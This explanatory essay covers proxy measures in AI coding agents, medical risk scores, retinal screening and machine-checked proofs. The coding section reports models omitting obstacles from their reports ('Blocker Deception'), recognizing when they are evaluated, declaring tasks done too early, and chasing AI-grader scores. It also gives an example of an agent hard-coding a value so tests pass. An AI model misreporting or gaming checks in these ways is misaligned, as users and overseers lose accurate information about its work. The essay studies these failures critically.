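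Training could narrow the gap between passing tests and finishing the work if software could grade the qualities that tests miss. METR suggested in 2025 that language models might judge documentation and readability well enough to provide a training reward. The risk is that their grades become another imperfect proxy for finished work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, argues that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not match what the user intended. This is one commentator's interpretation of the model's behavior, not a measurement.

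### Arranging a project for an agent

Developers can also change the project instead of waiting for a better model. METR did some of this in its 2025 study. It built an environment for each task with the necessary software installed, so the agent could start writing code at once. It also used projects whose developers discuss everything in public. In many companies, the reason for a rule exists only in an old chat message or someone's memory, where an agent can't find it.

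A common change is to add an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md, which the agent reads before it starts. The file might give the command for running the tests, the formatting rules and a list of folders to leave alone. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems its maintainers found. New developers can use the file too, just as Klarna's human agents benefited from the manuals the company rewrote for its AI assistant. Other changes are less clearly useful to people.

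| Change | Who benefits besides the agent | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Written setup and style rules | New developers | The file goes out of date |
| Smaller tasks | Reviewers, who read less at once | Nobody reviews the overall design |
| More tests | Anyone who changes the code later | Tests can preserve a misunderstanding |
| A language with stricter automatic checks | Developers, who find some errors sooner | Staff may have to learn it |
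| A language chosen because models write it well | Perhaps nobody | The team may struggle to review the code |
| Accepting duplicated or undocumented code | Nobody | People find the project harder to maintain |

Task size makes a large difference. The human fixes in METR's 2026 sample changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the 2025 study. Dividing a 500-line job into 30 small ones would make each patch easier to write, test and review. But the duplicated character routine would probably look harmless in a small patch, and 30 such patches could add a lot of duplication that no reviewer had approved as a whole.

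More tests help only if they check the right behavior. If the agent that returned the list had also written the tests, it could have added one confirming that the function returns the list, and that test would have passed whether or not the maintainers wanted that behavior. A person has to decide what the function should do before a test can check for it.

Some arrangements serve the agent almost exclusively. InfoQ describes an experimental feature of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that lets it search its earlier work and keep notes when a job involves more text than the model can take in at once. This is no more a problem than a bigger bin for tomatoes, as long as the developers don't come to depend on notes they never read.

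Changing what maintainers accept is different, because it can make the gap appear to close without improving the code. METR warned that review standards may shift as agents write and review more code. If maintainers became used to duplication and thin documentation, this specification drift would raise merge rates.

A lower standard might be justified if agents did all the later maintenance. METR considers whether documentation and tidy formatting might matter less to an AI, which has more memorized knowledge and a better short-term memory than a person. It thinks this somewhat unlikely, because these qualities seem useful to anyone working on a large, complex project. To check whether their standard has drifted, maintainers could keep a set of old patches, occasionally mix them, unlabeled, with new ones, and see whether reviewers accept any that they once rejected. Cotton classing offices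 keep physical samples for much the same reason.

### Obstacles left out of the report

A person who delegates hours of work to an agent may read its final report more carefully than its code. An honest report can make up for unfinished work, because the reader knows what remains to be done. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behavior under the name "Blocker Deception."

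Suppose a developer asks an agent to make an online shop charge the correct sales tax, but the file of tax rates is missing. The agent fills in a single rate so that the program runs. If the tests use only that rate, they pass. If the agent reports the missing file, there is a short delay while someone finds it; otherwise, the shop could charge thousands of customers the wrong amount.

OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced the omissions. This change to the agent's surroundings takes little effort and helps the user directly, because it restores information that a passing test can't provide. But the instructions are part of Codex, not the models, so a company that builds its own agent on those models would presumably need to write similar instructions and test whether they work.

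The tests may understate the problem, because a model that recognizes a test may report more carefully there than in ordinary use. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's finding that Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being evaluated. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports a related complaint from early users that the model declared tasks complete too soon, along with OpenAI's reply that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements.

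A user can rely less on the agent's report by asking for evidence that is easy to check. METR's 2025 instructions required the agent to show that its patch solved the problem, write steps for testing it, follow those steps and include the output. A missing file is easier to detect when the agent has to show the program running on real data, though someone still has to look at the output.

### Counting how much people use AI

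Some companies have begun to judge employees partly by whether they use these tools. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that he expected everyone to use AI and that performance and peer reviews would include questions about it. Employers have sensible reasons to ask, since people need practice to learn what an agent does well, and a company that pays for a tool will want to know whether employees use it.

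Usage, though, is a less direct measure of performance than a test result. The number of prompts or the amount spent on a model shows only that an employee used the model, while a passing test at least shows that the code does something right.

The Ruby on Rails results show that spending can be a misleading measure of finished work. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each solved 58 of the 63 runs, but Fable 5.1 cost $75 in total and Opus 5 cost $120. An employer who ranked staff by spending would put the Opus 5 user 60 percent ahead. An employee using the older Claude Fable 5 would rank higher still, having spent $146 to solve one run fewer.

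More AI use doesn't necessarily mean faster work either. METR found in 2025 that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used the AI tools of the time. It later suggested that this result was somewhat less surprising given the gap between passing tests and satisfying a maintainer. An employer who judged the developers in that experiment only by their AI use would have rewarded the slower way of working. Today's tools are much better, so the slowdown may well have disappeared.

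If pay depends on a count of AI use, employees may neglect work that the count leaves out, which is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described. That work might include reviewing a colleague's patch or deleting code that nobody needs. Someone who reviews an agent's 500-line patch and finds a duplicated routine may record no AI use. Asking about AI in a performance review is less likely to cause this problem than ranking people by how much they use it, because a manager can hear why someone chose not to use an agent for a particular job.

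## Medical AI: cost in place of need, and photographs a machine can read

American health systems judged patients' needs by the cost of their care for a reason similar to why employers count how often staff use AI: the records already exist. Insurance claims list every payment, but no record gives a single figure for how sick someone is. Because it used cost to measure need, a widely used program passed over many of the sicker patients. An eye-screening system tested in Thai clinics had a problem with its input instead. It was accurate on the photographs it accepted, but it rejected many that nurses took in ordinary conditions.

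### Choosing patients by their future bills

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programs that offer people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps choose who gets them. Health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the largest, using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to calculate a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the program, and the hospital asked doctors to consider it for patients above the 55th.

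The algorithm was meant to find people with complex health needs, but it predicted patients' total medical spending in the following year. It predicted spending well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same scores. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia.

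Unequal access to care explains how both results can be true. Suppose a year of treatment costs $2,000 per illness for a patient who gets all the care they need, and $1,600 for one who misses a fifth of it. If the first patient has four illnesses and the second has five, treating each one costs $8,000 a year. A perfect forecast of cost gives them the same score, although the second patient is sicker.

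In the hospital's records, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues considered other barriers that might explain the gap, such as transportation, jobs and child care, mistrust of the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Leaving race out of the inputs could not fix the bias, because it was in the costs that the algorithm predicted.

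### Predicting illness instead

To estimate how many patients the program was missing, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a corrected rule. They repeatedly replaced a White patient above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A rule that chose the sickest people would probably produce a lower share, because the simulation never brought in a sicker White patient from below the cutoff.

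A second experiment was closer to what a developer could do. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms that differed only in the variable they predicted. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each algorithm scored highest. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Variable predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
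|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The new group also accounted for about 40 percent more of the illness than the group selected by total cost, and almost as much of the avoidable cost. A hospital that wanted to prevent emergencies would therefore have lost very little by changing the variable it predicted.

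Doctors had a chance to correct the scores but made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. The figure would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 percent if it had chosen the ones with the worst predicted health.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. In 2019 they planned to build on this work in a future version of the algorithm.

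The case soon became a standard warning about proxies. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, used it to argue that developers should work out what causes a measurement before they train on it. A diagram of those causes would show that both illness and access to care affect spending.

### A goal misstated from the start

The algorithm's developers seem to have used cost, a poor stand-in for illness, from the beginning. Nothing in the study suggests that the algorithm once predicted illness and later switched to cost, so this was probably not specification drift.

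They had a partial defense, because care management is meant to save money as well as help patients. The Society of Actuaries had also judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. But total cost was a poor choice even for saving money. These programs work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in the hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home, so avoidable cost is a better measure for that purpose.

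The industry judged these algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost, which made the mistake harder to notice. A developer whose algorithm met that standard had little reason to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict. This resembles surrogation, because cost was treated as if it were need. The hospital's records could expose the error, but only if someone compared patients' illness with their scores separately for each group. Patients whom the algorithm passed over would probably never know they had been scored.

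### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, causing diabetic retinopathy, which can lead to blindness if nobody catches it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, half of them in Bangkok. The health ministry aimed to screen 60 percent of diabetic patients a year but was reaching fewer than half.

Nurses photographed patients' retinas and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) found that most nurses felt able to recognize an abnormal eye but could not judge the severity of the disease. They often emailed several weeks' worth of normal-looking images at once, then waited another week or two for an answer. Google's system was supposed to give a result in less than ten minutes. Nurses also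 hoped it would back up their own readings with doctors, who, one nurse said, "don't believe us."

Beede's team visited 11 clinics over eight months. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any image below a certain standard, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or time off work. Nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs, and some believed the rejected ones showed healthy eyes. Slow internet connections added to the delays. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in its first two hours.

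Refusing unclear images is safer because a blur or dark patch may cover the damaged part of the retina, and a patient wrongly told that all is well may not return for a year or more. The refusals were also not simply too strict. In an earlier Thai study, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) had a panel of specialists review a sample of images on which the algorithm and the local grader disagreed about readability. The panel agreed with the algorithm 71 percent of the time.

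### Two hundred unreadable photographs

The 2019 study also shows how an accuracy figure can leave patients out. It excluded 4,595 of its 29,943 images because the algorithm, the local grader or both had marked them unreadable. Among the rest, the algorithm caught 96.8 percent of the images with disease serious enough for referral and correctly cleared 95.6 percent of the others. The corresponding figures for local graders were 73.4 percent and 98 percent. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues acknowledged that excluding unreadable images may have inflated the algorithm's performance.

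Suppose these rates apply to 1,000 imaginary patients with one photograph each. Of these patients, 120 need a referral, close to the 12 percent of readable images in the study, and the system rejects 200 photographs, as in the Thai clinics. Suppose also that disease is equally common among patients with readable and unreadable photographs, and that everyone the algorithm refers for disease sees a specialist. The algorithm then finds 93 of the 96 sick patients with readable photographs and sends 31 healthy ones to a specialist. Its accuracy on accepted images is 96 percent, but how well the clinic serves all 1,000 patients also depends on what happens to the 200 whose photographs were rejected.

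| What happens to the 200 | Sick patients who are found, out of 120 | Healthy patients who travel to a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody follows them up | 93 | 31 |
| The clinic refers them all, and half go | 105 | 119 |
| The clinic refers them all, and all go | 117 | 207 |
| A specialist reviews the photographs first, settles 150 correctly and refers 50 | 117 | 75 |

The algorithm is equally accurate in every row, yet the number of sick patients found varies by 24 and the number of wasted trips by 176. Even the first row may improve on the old system. Local graders reading all 1,000 photographs at their 2019 accuracy would find about 88 sick patients. This comparison makes the algorithm look better than it is if unreadable photographs come more often from diseased eyes, which is plausible.

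The last row of the table resembles a change the Google team made during the study. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that eye specialists began reviewing unreadable images alongside patients' medical records, instead of the clinic automatically referring every patient whose image was unreadable. This reduced unnecessary travel and missed work. The reviews take some specialist time, but much less than reading every photograph would. The figure of 150 settled cases is illustrative.

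### Better photographs

Clinics can also change the surroundings so that the machine can read more of the photographs. Floridi would call this enveloping, and most of it does patients no harm. A darker room or a better camera helps a human grader as much as a machine. *Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Color Retinal Photographs* (2023) suggests using drops to widen patients' pupils. The drops are a greater burden on patients because they may blur vision for hours.

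Training whoever takes the photographs may matter most. In an American study reported by MDedge, 42.5 percent of photographs from primary care clinics were unreadable, compared with 14.5 percent from specialty clinics. The specialty clinics had a trained eye photographer, while medical assistants took the pictures in primary care. The patients may have differed too, so training might not remove the whole gap. Still, the comparison points to a problem for the technology, because photographs are likely to be worst where specialists are scarce, which is where it is most useful.

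The other possibility is to improve the algorithm. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* covered 19,408 images from eight types of camera, and 20.9 percent of the images were unreadable. The algorithm still outperformed human graders on the unreadable images. This suggests that a rejected image often contains some useful information, though the algorithm may still not be accurate enough on such images to justify sending a patient home.

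### Later trials and the images they leave out

A larger trial supported the claim that the system was accurate in clinics. Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, analyzed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system caught 91.4 percent of cases that threatened vision, compared with 84.8 percent for the regional retina specialists. Both correctly cleared about 95 percent of the other patients. The specialists reviewed every image as a safety measure.

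The trial referred 31.5 percent of patients, but that total includes referrals for unreadable images and poor eyesight as well as for disease. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) says between 8 and 39 percent of images in the trial were rejected. With a range that wide, an average rejection rate would be little use to a clinic deciding whether to adopt the system.

Researchers still count unreadable images in different ways, and, as with Fin's resolution rate, the result depends on which cases remain in the denominator. *Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy*, which pools earlier studies, excludes these images because they could distort the assessment of the AI. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring how well an algorithm recognizes disease. An Australian study, *Real-world artificial intelligence-based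 opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*, counted a patient as positive if the AI could not read an image from either eye, because national guidelines say such patients should be referred.

In the example of 1,000 patients, the Australian rule would raise the share of sick patients found from 96.8 to 97.5 percent, but lower the share of healthy patients correctly cleared from 95.6 to about 76 percent. A clinic manager needs the figures for healthy patients, along with the number of people who attend their referral.

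An algorithm can also accept photographs it should reject, so a low rejection rate is a poor target by itself. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, published in 2025, tested an algorithm on 686 eyes at a community health center in Moga, India. Human graders found 50 of the eyes unreadable, and 21 of those had cataracts. The algorithm rejected only 4 eyes, none with a cataract, so it gave results for eyes that the graders thought nobody could judge from the photograph. It also caught only 26.5 percent of cases of diabetic macular edema, a swelling at the center of the retina.

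Screening programs can avoid much of this problem by sending doubtful images to people. In Scotland, software separates readable images with no disease from everything else, and human graders look at the rest. *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme* describes a newer algorithm for the same purpose, which flags both unreadable and diseased eyes. Retinal Physician reports that the algorithm could cut manual grading to about 44 percent of screening visits while detecting 96.6 percent of observable disease. A grader then reviews any unreadable photograph, and the patient does not necessarily have to travel.

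Software that works well in one program can fail in another. An older Scottish system called iGradingM was safe and cost-effective in Scotland, according to the same study. When researchers tried it on English photographs, it classified every patient as diseased or unreadable, so it could not have reduced the workload.

### What medical AI is judged by now

In 2020, American and European rules for approving medical AI focused on accuracy and did not require proof that patients benefited. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, made a similar criticism of the Thai trial. They considered benefits such as better attendance at referrals "implied but unproven," and pointed out that a correctly diagnosed patient may have nowhere to go for treatment.

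Recent tests measure more than accuracy. Retinal Physician describes a 2025 comparison of eight systems on 201,438 screening visits in North East London. The systems caught between 95.8 and 99.5 percent of cases of the most advanced form of the disease, compared with 96.4 percent for first-stage human graders. They differed far more in how often they flagged patients with no visible disease, from 4.3 percent for the best to 61.4 percent for the worst. Across England's 2.2 million annual visits, the best system would remove about 1.7 million from the human graders' queue, and the worst only 572,000. The comparison also checked results by age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation and found them largely consistent. Comparing illness across groups in the same way would have revealed the problem with the American risk scores.

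Evidence on attendance has improved too. In 2023, the review that recommended pupil drops said nobody had proved that AI increased screening or follow-up. Two years later, *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* combined several studies and concluded that it did increase follow-up. But those studies lacked data on unreadable images, so they don't show how many people dropped out because the machine could not give them a result. In a randomized trial with young diabetic patients, everyone offered AI screening at the point of care completed an eye exam, compared with 22 percent of those referred to an eye care provider. Much of the benefit comes from letting patients finish the exam on the spot.

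Chatbots that answer medical questions also struggle with untidy input. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots identified medical problems with 95 percent accuracy in the lab. When volunteers described the problems to them, the results were worse than with a Google search, because of how the volunteers wrote their prompts. A test that supplies a complete description of the symptoms leaves out the work of getting one from the patient.

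Google's eye-screening system has moved beyond trials. In October 2024, Google licensed it to three partners who aim to provide 6 million free screenings in India and Thailand over ten years, according to CRST Europe's *Google’s Diabetic Retinopathy AI Model Licensed for Use in India and Thailand* (2024). Google Research has since reported that patients can get a diagnosis in as little as two minutes. That speed matters to someone who has been waiting since six in the morning, and providing many screenings where there were few is an achievement. But screening saves sight only if patients who need treatment get it in time.

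England has records that come closer to that goal. By 2009–10, about six years after its national screening program began, diabetic retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certifiable blindness among working-age adults, for the first time in at least five decades. Human graders read the photographs. Better treatment of diabetes may also have contributed to the change, but a record of who goes blind would include people whose photographs nobody could read.

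## Mathematics: proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians want a proof to establish that a theorem is true, and they usually want to understand why as well. For most of the subject's history, checking a proof served both purposes, because nobody could check a proof without following it. Proof assistants such as Lean, which are programs that check a proof step by step, can now confirm that a theorem is true even if no person has read the proof.

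Proofs have to change before a program can check them. An ordinary proof skips steps that an expert can fill in, while a formal proof breaks every step into pieces basic enough for a computer to check. This rewriting used to be so slow that few people attempted it for long proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's AI agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in about 13 million lines of code. By November the company could do it in 30 hours.

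### What Lean checks

A theorem in Lean has a statement and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement. People can also export a proof and check it independently, as Lean's chief architect notes in *Lean* (de Moura, 2026). This is useful because Lean has had at least one soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept an invalid proof.

Like a software test, the kernel checks only what someone wrote down. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove, is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard wrote a short Lean version that looks right but omits the condition that the numbers be positive. Lean's natural numbers include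 zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so his version is false and can be disproved in one line.

Lean does not flag the faulty statement. It would reject any proof of the statement but accept a proof that the statement is false. In tests such as Epoch AI's benchmark of Erdős problems, a model has to prove either a conjecture or its negation, so it could earn credit by disproving a statement that is false because of a typo.

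A mistake that makes a hard statement easy to prove attracts less suspicion than one that lets a computer appear to refute Fermat's Last Theorem. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately made a mistake of the first kind in stating Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. He replaced the equation *p* + *q* = *n* with, in effect, *p* + *q* − *n* = 0. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 = 0, and the primes 3 and 3 pass as a solution for 20. The same pair passes for every even number from 6 up. Of the 999,998 even numbers he tested, the pair was right only for 6, yet the proof passed all six kernel checks.

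### The missing condition in Erdős problem 124

People can make the same kind of mistake without a computer. Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which a website now collects. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved problem 124 in Lean.

The problem is whether you can make every sufficiently large whole number by adding powers of certain bases, using each power of each base at most once. With the bases 3, 4 and 7, for example, you can use 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on; 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on; and 1, 7, 49 and so on. Erdős asked this about any set of different bases *d*, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, they add up to exactly 1.

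If the sums may include 1, the zeroth power of every base, the problem is easy. It can be solved by listing the powers in order and comparing each with the sum of all the powers before it.

| Next power | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 16 | 27 | 49 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the earlier ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 17 | 26 | 42 | 69 | 118 |

No power exceeds the sum of the earlier powers by more than 1, so every whole number can be made. This condition is called Brown's criterion. To see that it always holds here, let *x* be the next power on the list. For each base *d*, the powers smaller than *x* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1). Adding these amounts for all the bases gives at least *x* − 1, because the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1.

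Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li had posed a harder version in 1996. In their version, the sums start from the first power of each base, or a higher one, and no factor greater than 1 divides all the bases. Without that condition, every base could be even, and then every sum would be even too. With the 1s gone, powers of 3, 4 and 7 cannot add up to 5, 8, 24 or 33, and the problem is to prove that every large enough number can still be made. They proved this for 3, 4 and 7 but not in general.

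Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, explained that Erdős stated the problem in three papers and left out a key hypothesis in two of them. Aristotle proved the version without that hypothesis. Boris Alexeev, who ran the system, believed the Lean statement was faithful to the problem on the website, and even slightly stronger. He seems to have been right, but the problem as worded on the website was easier than the 1996 problem, which Aristotle's proof did not settle.

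The proof was a small discovery, since nobody had noticed that the weaker version was easy, but solving the problem the four had posed would have been a much bigger one. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked other Lean users whether the result was a big deal, Buzzard replied that "before everyone goes crazy," someone who cared about Erdős problems should confirm the statement.

### Errors in the enormous theorem

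Formal checking has large benefits when the statement is right. In mathematics, a group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. They announced it as complete in 1983, but one gap remained until a 1,221-page paper closed it in 2004, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

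Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which rewrote the whole proof in Lean in 24 days. The result is 43.1 million lines long. They also found many errors in the published work. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses, but Axiom singled out 34 departures from the published record as more serious.

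The worst concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification depends. Walter's 1986 proof relies on a claim that fails for the group PSL₂(49). Cook (2026) emphasizes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem itself is true. Axiom's team worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to prove a new theorem that fills the gap. Experts apparently overlooked the bad step for 40 years, which is easy to do when they already believe the conclusion.

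Formal checking has helped with other long proofs too. Harald Helfgott announced in 2013 that he had proved that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. He then had to repair the argument, which grew to more than 500 pages, and few people could check it all. A formal check completed in November 2026 confirmed the proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Three of them, none with a Lean proof, have since been retracted because of a sign error.

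Formalizing a proof can help its author understand it. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, challenged Lean users to check one of his theorems. He had been "obsessed" with the proof for much of 2019, according to a talk by Lean (2026), and still had small doubts. The check succeeded, and Scholze later said it had taught him what made the argument work. But people did most of that formalizing by hand and discussed it with Scholze as they went, and there are fewer such conversations when agents rewrite a proof in 24 days.

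### Checking the statement

Because the kernel checks the proof, the reader only has to check the statement, but that can still be a lot of work. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the Lean code covered the main theorem in these cases, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume that it did.

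Axiom's statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those for the 26 exceptional, or "sporadic," groups. He considers the existence of Axiom's proof the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence that no faulty definition left a group off the list, because an omission would have made the theorem false and the agents could not have proved it. It is much weaker evidence that no definition let too much onto the list, because that error would make the theorem easier to prove.

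OpenAI used AI to prove that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. Five outside experts reviewed the work. Their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), explains that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid. The hard part was deciding "whether the theorem proved is the one announced." OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The reviewers wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

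An earlier paper, *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026), proved in Lean that a free field, whose particles do not interact, satisfies a standard set of axioms for quantum field theory. A theorem stating only that some theory satisfies those axioms could therefore mislead, because the free field would make it true without anyone having constructed Yang–Mills theory.

Several precautions make a faithful statement more likely:

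- Write the statement before the AI starts on the proof. Lean Eval, a benchmark, has its authors write trusted statements once, and a separate program then judges each submission. For Erdős problem 367, Alexeev had Aristotle complete the formal proof but wrote the final statement by hand, according to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*.
- Use definitions that experts have already checked. Lean's main library, Mathlib, supplies many, but a proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture still needed over 10,000 further lines.
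- Try easy cases. Putting 20 into Karazoupis's version of Goldbach exposes the fault at once, because 3 + 3 is not 20.
- Prove known facts from the new definitions. A correct definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, should give it about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

Two teams could also write the formal statement separately and prove the two versions equivalent. None of these checks would have caught the trouble with problem 124, because its formal statement matched the published text. It took someone who knew the problem's history to notice the trouble.

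### Thurston on what proofs are for

Even if the statement is faithful and the proof correct, something might still be missing. The best-known account of what that is comes from the mathematician William Thurston's 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who wanted a clearer line between speculative mathematics and rigorous proof. Thurston thought the first question should be how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, not how they prove theorems, and he regarded proof as only part of advancing that understanding.

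One of his examples was the four-color theorem, that four colors are enough for any flat map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that worked through many cases. Thurston thought the proof was controversial because people wanted to understand the result, and a long computer check didn't help them do that. He thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about the result.

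Thurston drew another example from his own career. As a young man he quickly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, and published them in a form that few others could absorb. Within a few years people were leaving the field, although plenty of questions remained. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he left theorems for others to prove and spent more of his time on lectures, notes and shared ways of thinking, and that field grew. A company that releases 722 papers at once could have the same effect on many fields that Thurston's early work had on foliations.

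Thurston also believed that mathematicians become confident in a result mainly by thinking hard about the ideas, and much less by checking formal arguments line by line. Experts accepted a faulty proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which is a strong reason to want a machine to check it. But the theorem and the classification built on it were true, so the experts' sense of the subject had been more reliable than the written argument, which supports Thurston's view.

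### A counterexample and its explanation

The Jacobian conjecture shows that a verified answer can come well before an explanation. It concerns polynomial maps, which are rules that turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. The conjecture was that if a map's Jacobian, a quantity computed from the map, is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map can undo the original. Such a map can be undone near any given point, and the conjecture extended this to the whole space.

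In July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a map, found with the AI model Claude Fable, that refutes the conjecture in three dimensions. It turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into these three numbers:

(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map has a Jacobian of −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so you can't tell from the result which point it came from. A reader can check this by hand. For the second point, for example, 1 + *xy* is −1/2, and the first formula gives −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map in another proof assistant and note that Lean verifications appeared on the day of the announcement.

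None of this explains why such a map exists. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), published the next day, that in this form the map looks like "a massive miracle." For a map of this degree, 1,329 coefficients of the Jacobian have to vanish, and they all do. In the post, he tries to reduce the number of unexplained coincidences.

His explanation starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. If the cubic has three different linear factors, *A*, *B* and *C*, it could have come from *A* × *BC*, *B* × *AC* or *C* × *AB*, so three inputs give the same output. But changing the factors slightly does not turn *A* into *B*, so anyone who knows roughly which factor was the linear one can recover it, after fixing its scale. The map can therefore be undone locally but not globally, which is the property required for the counterexample.

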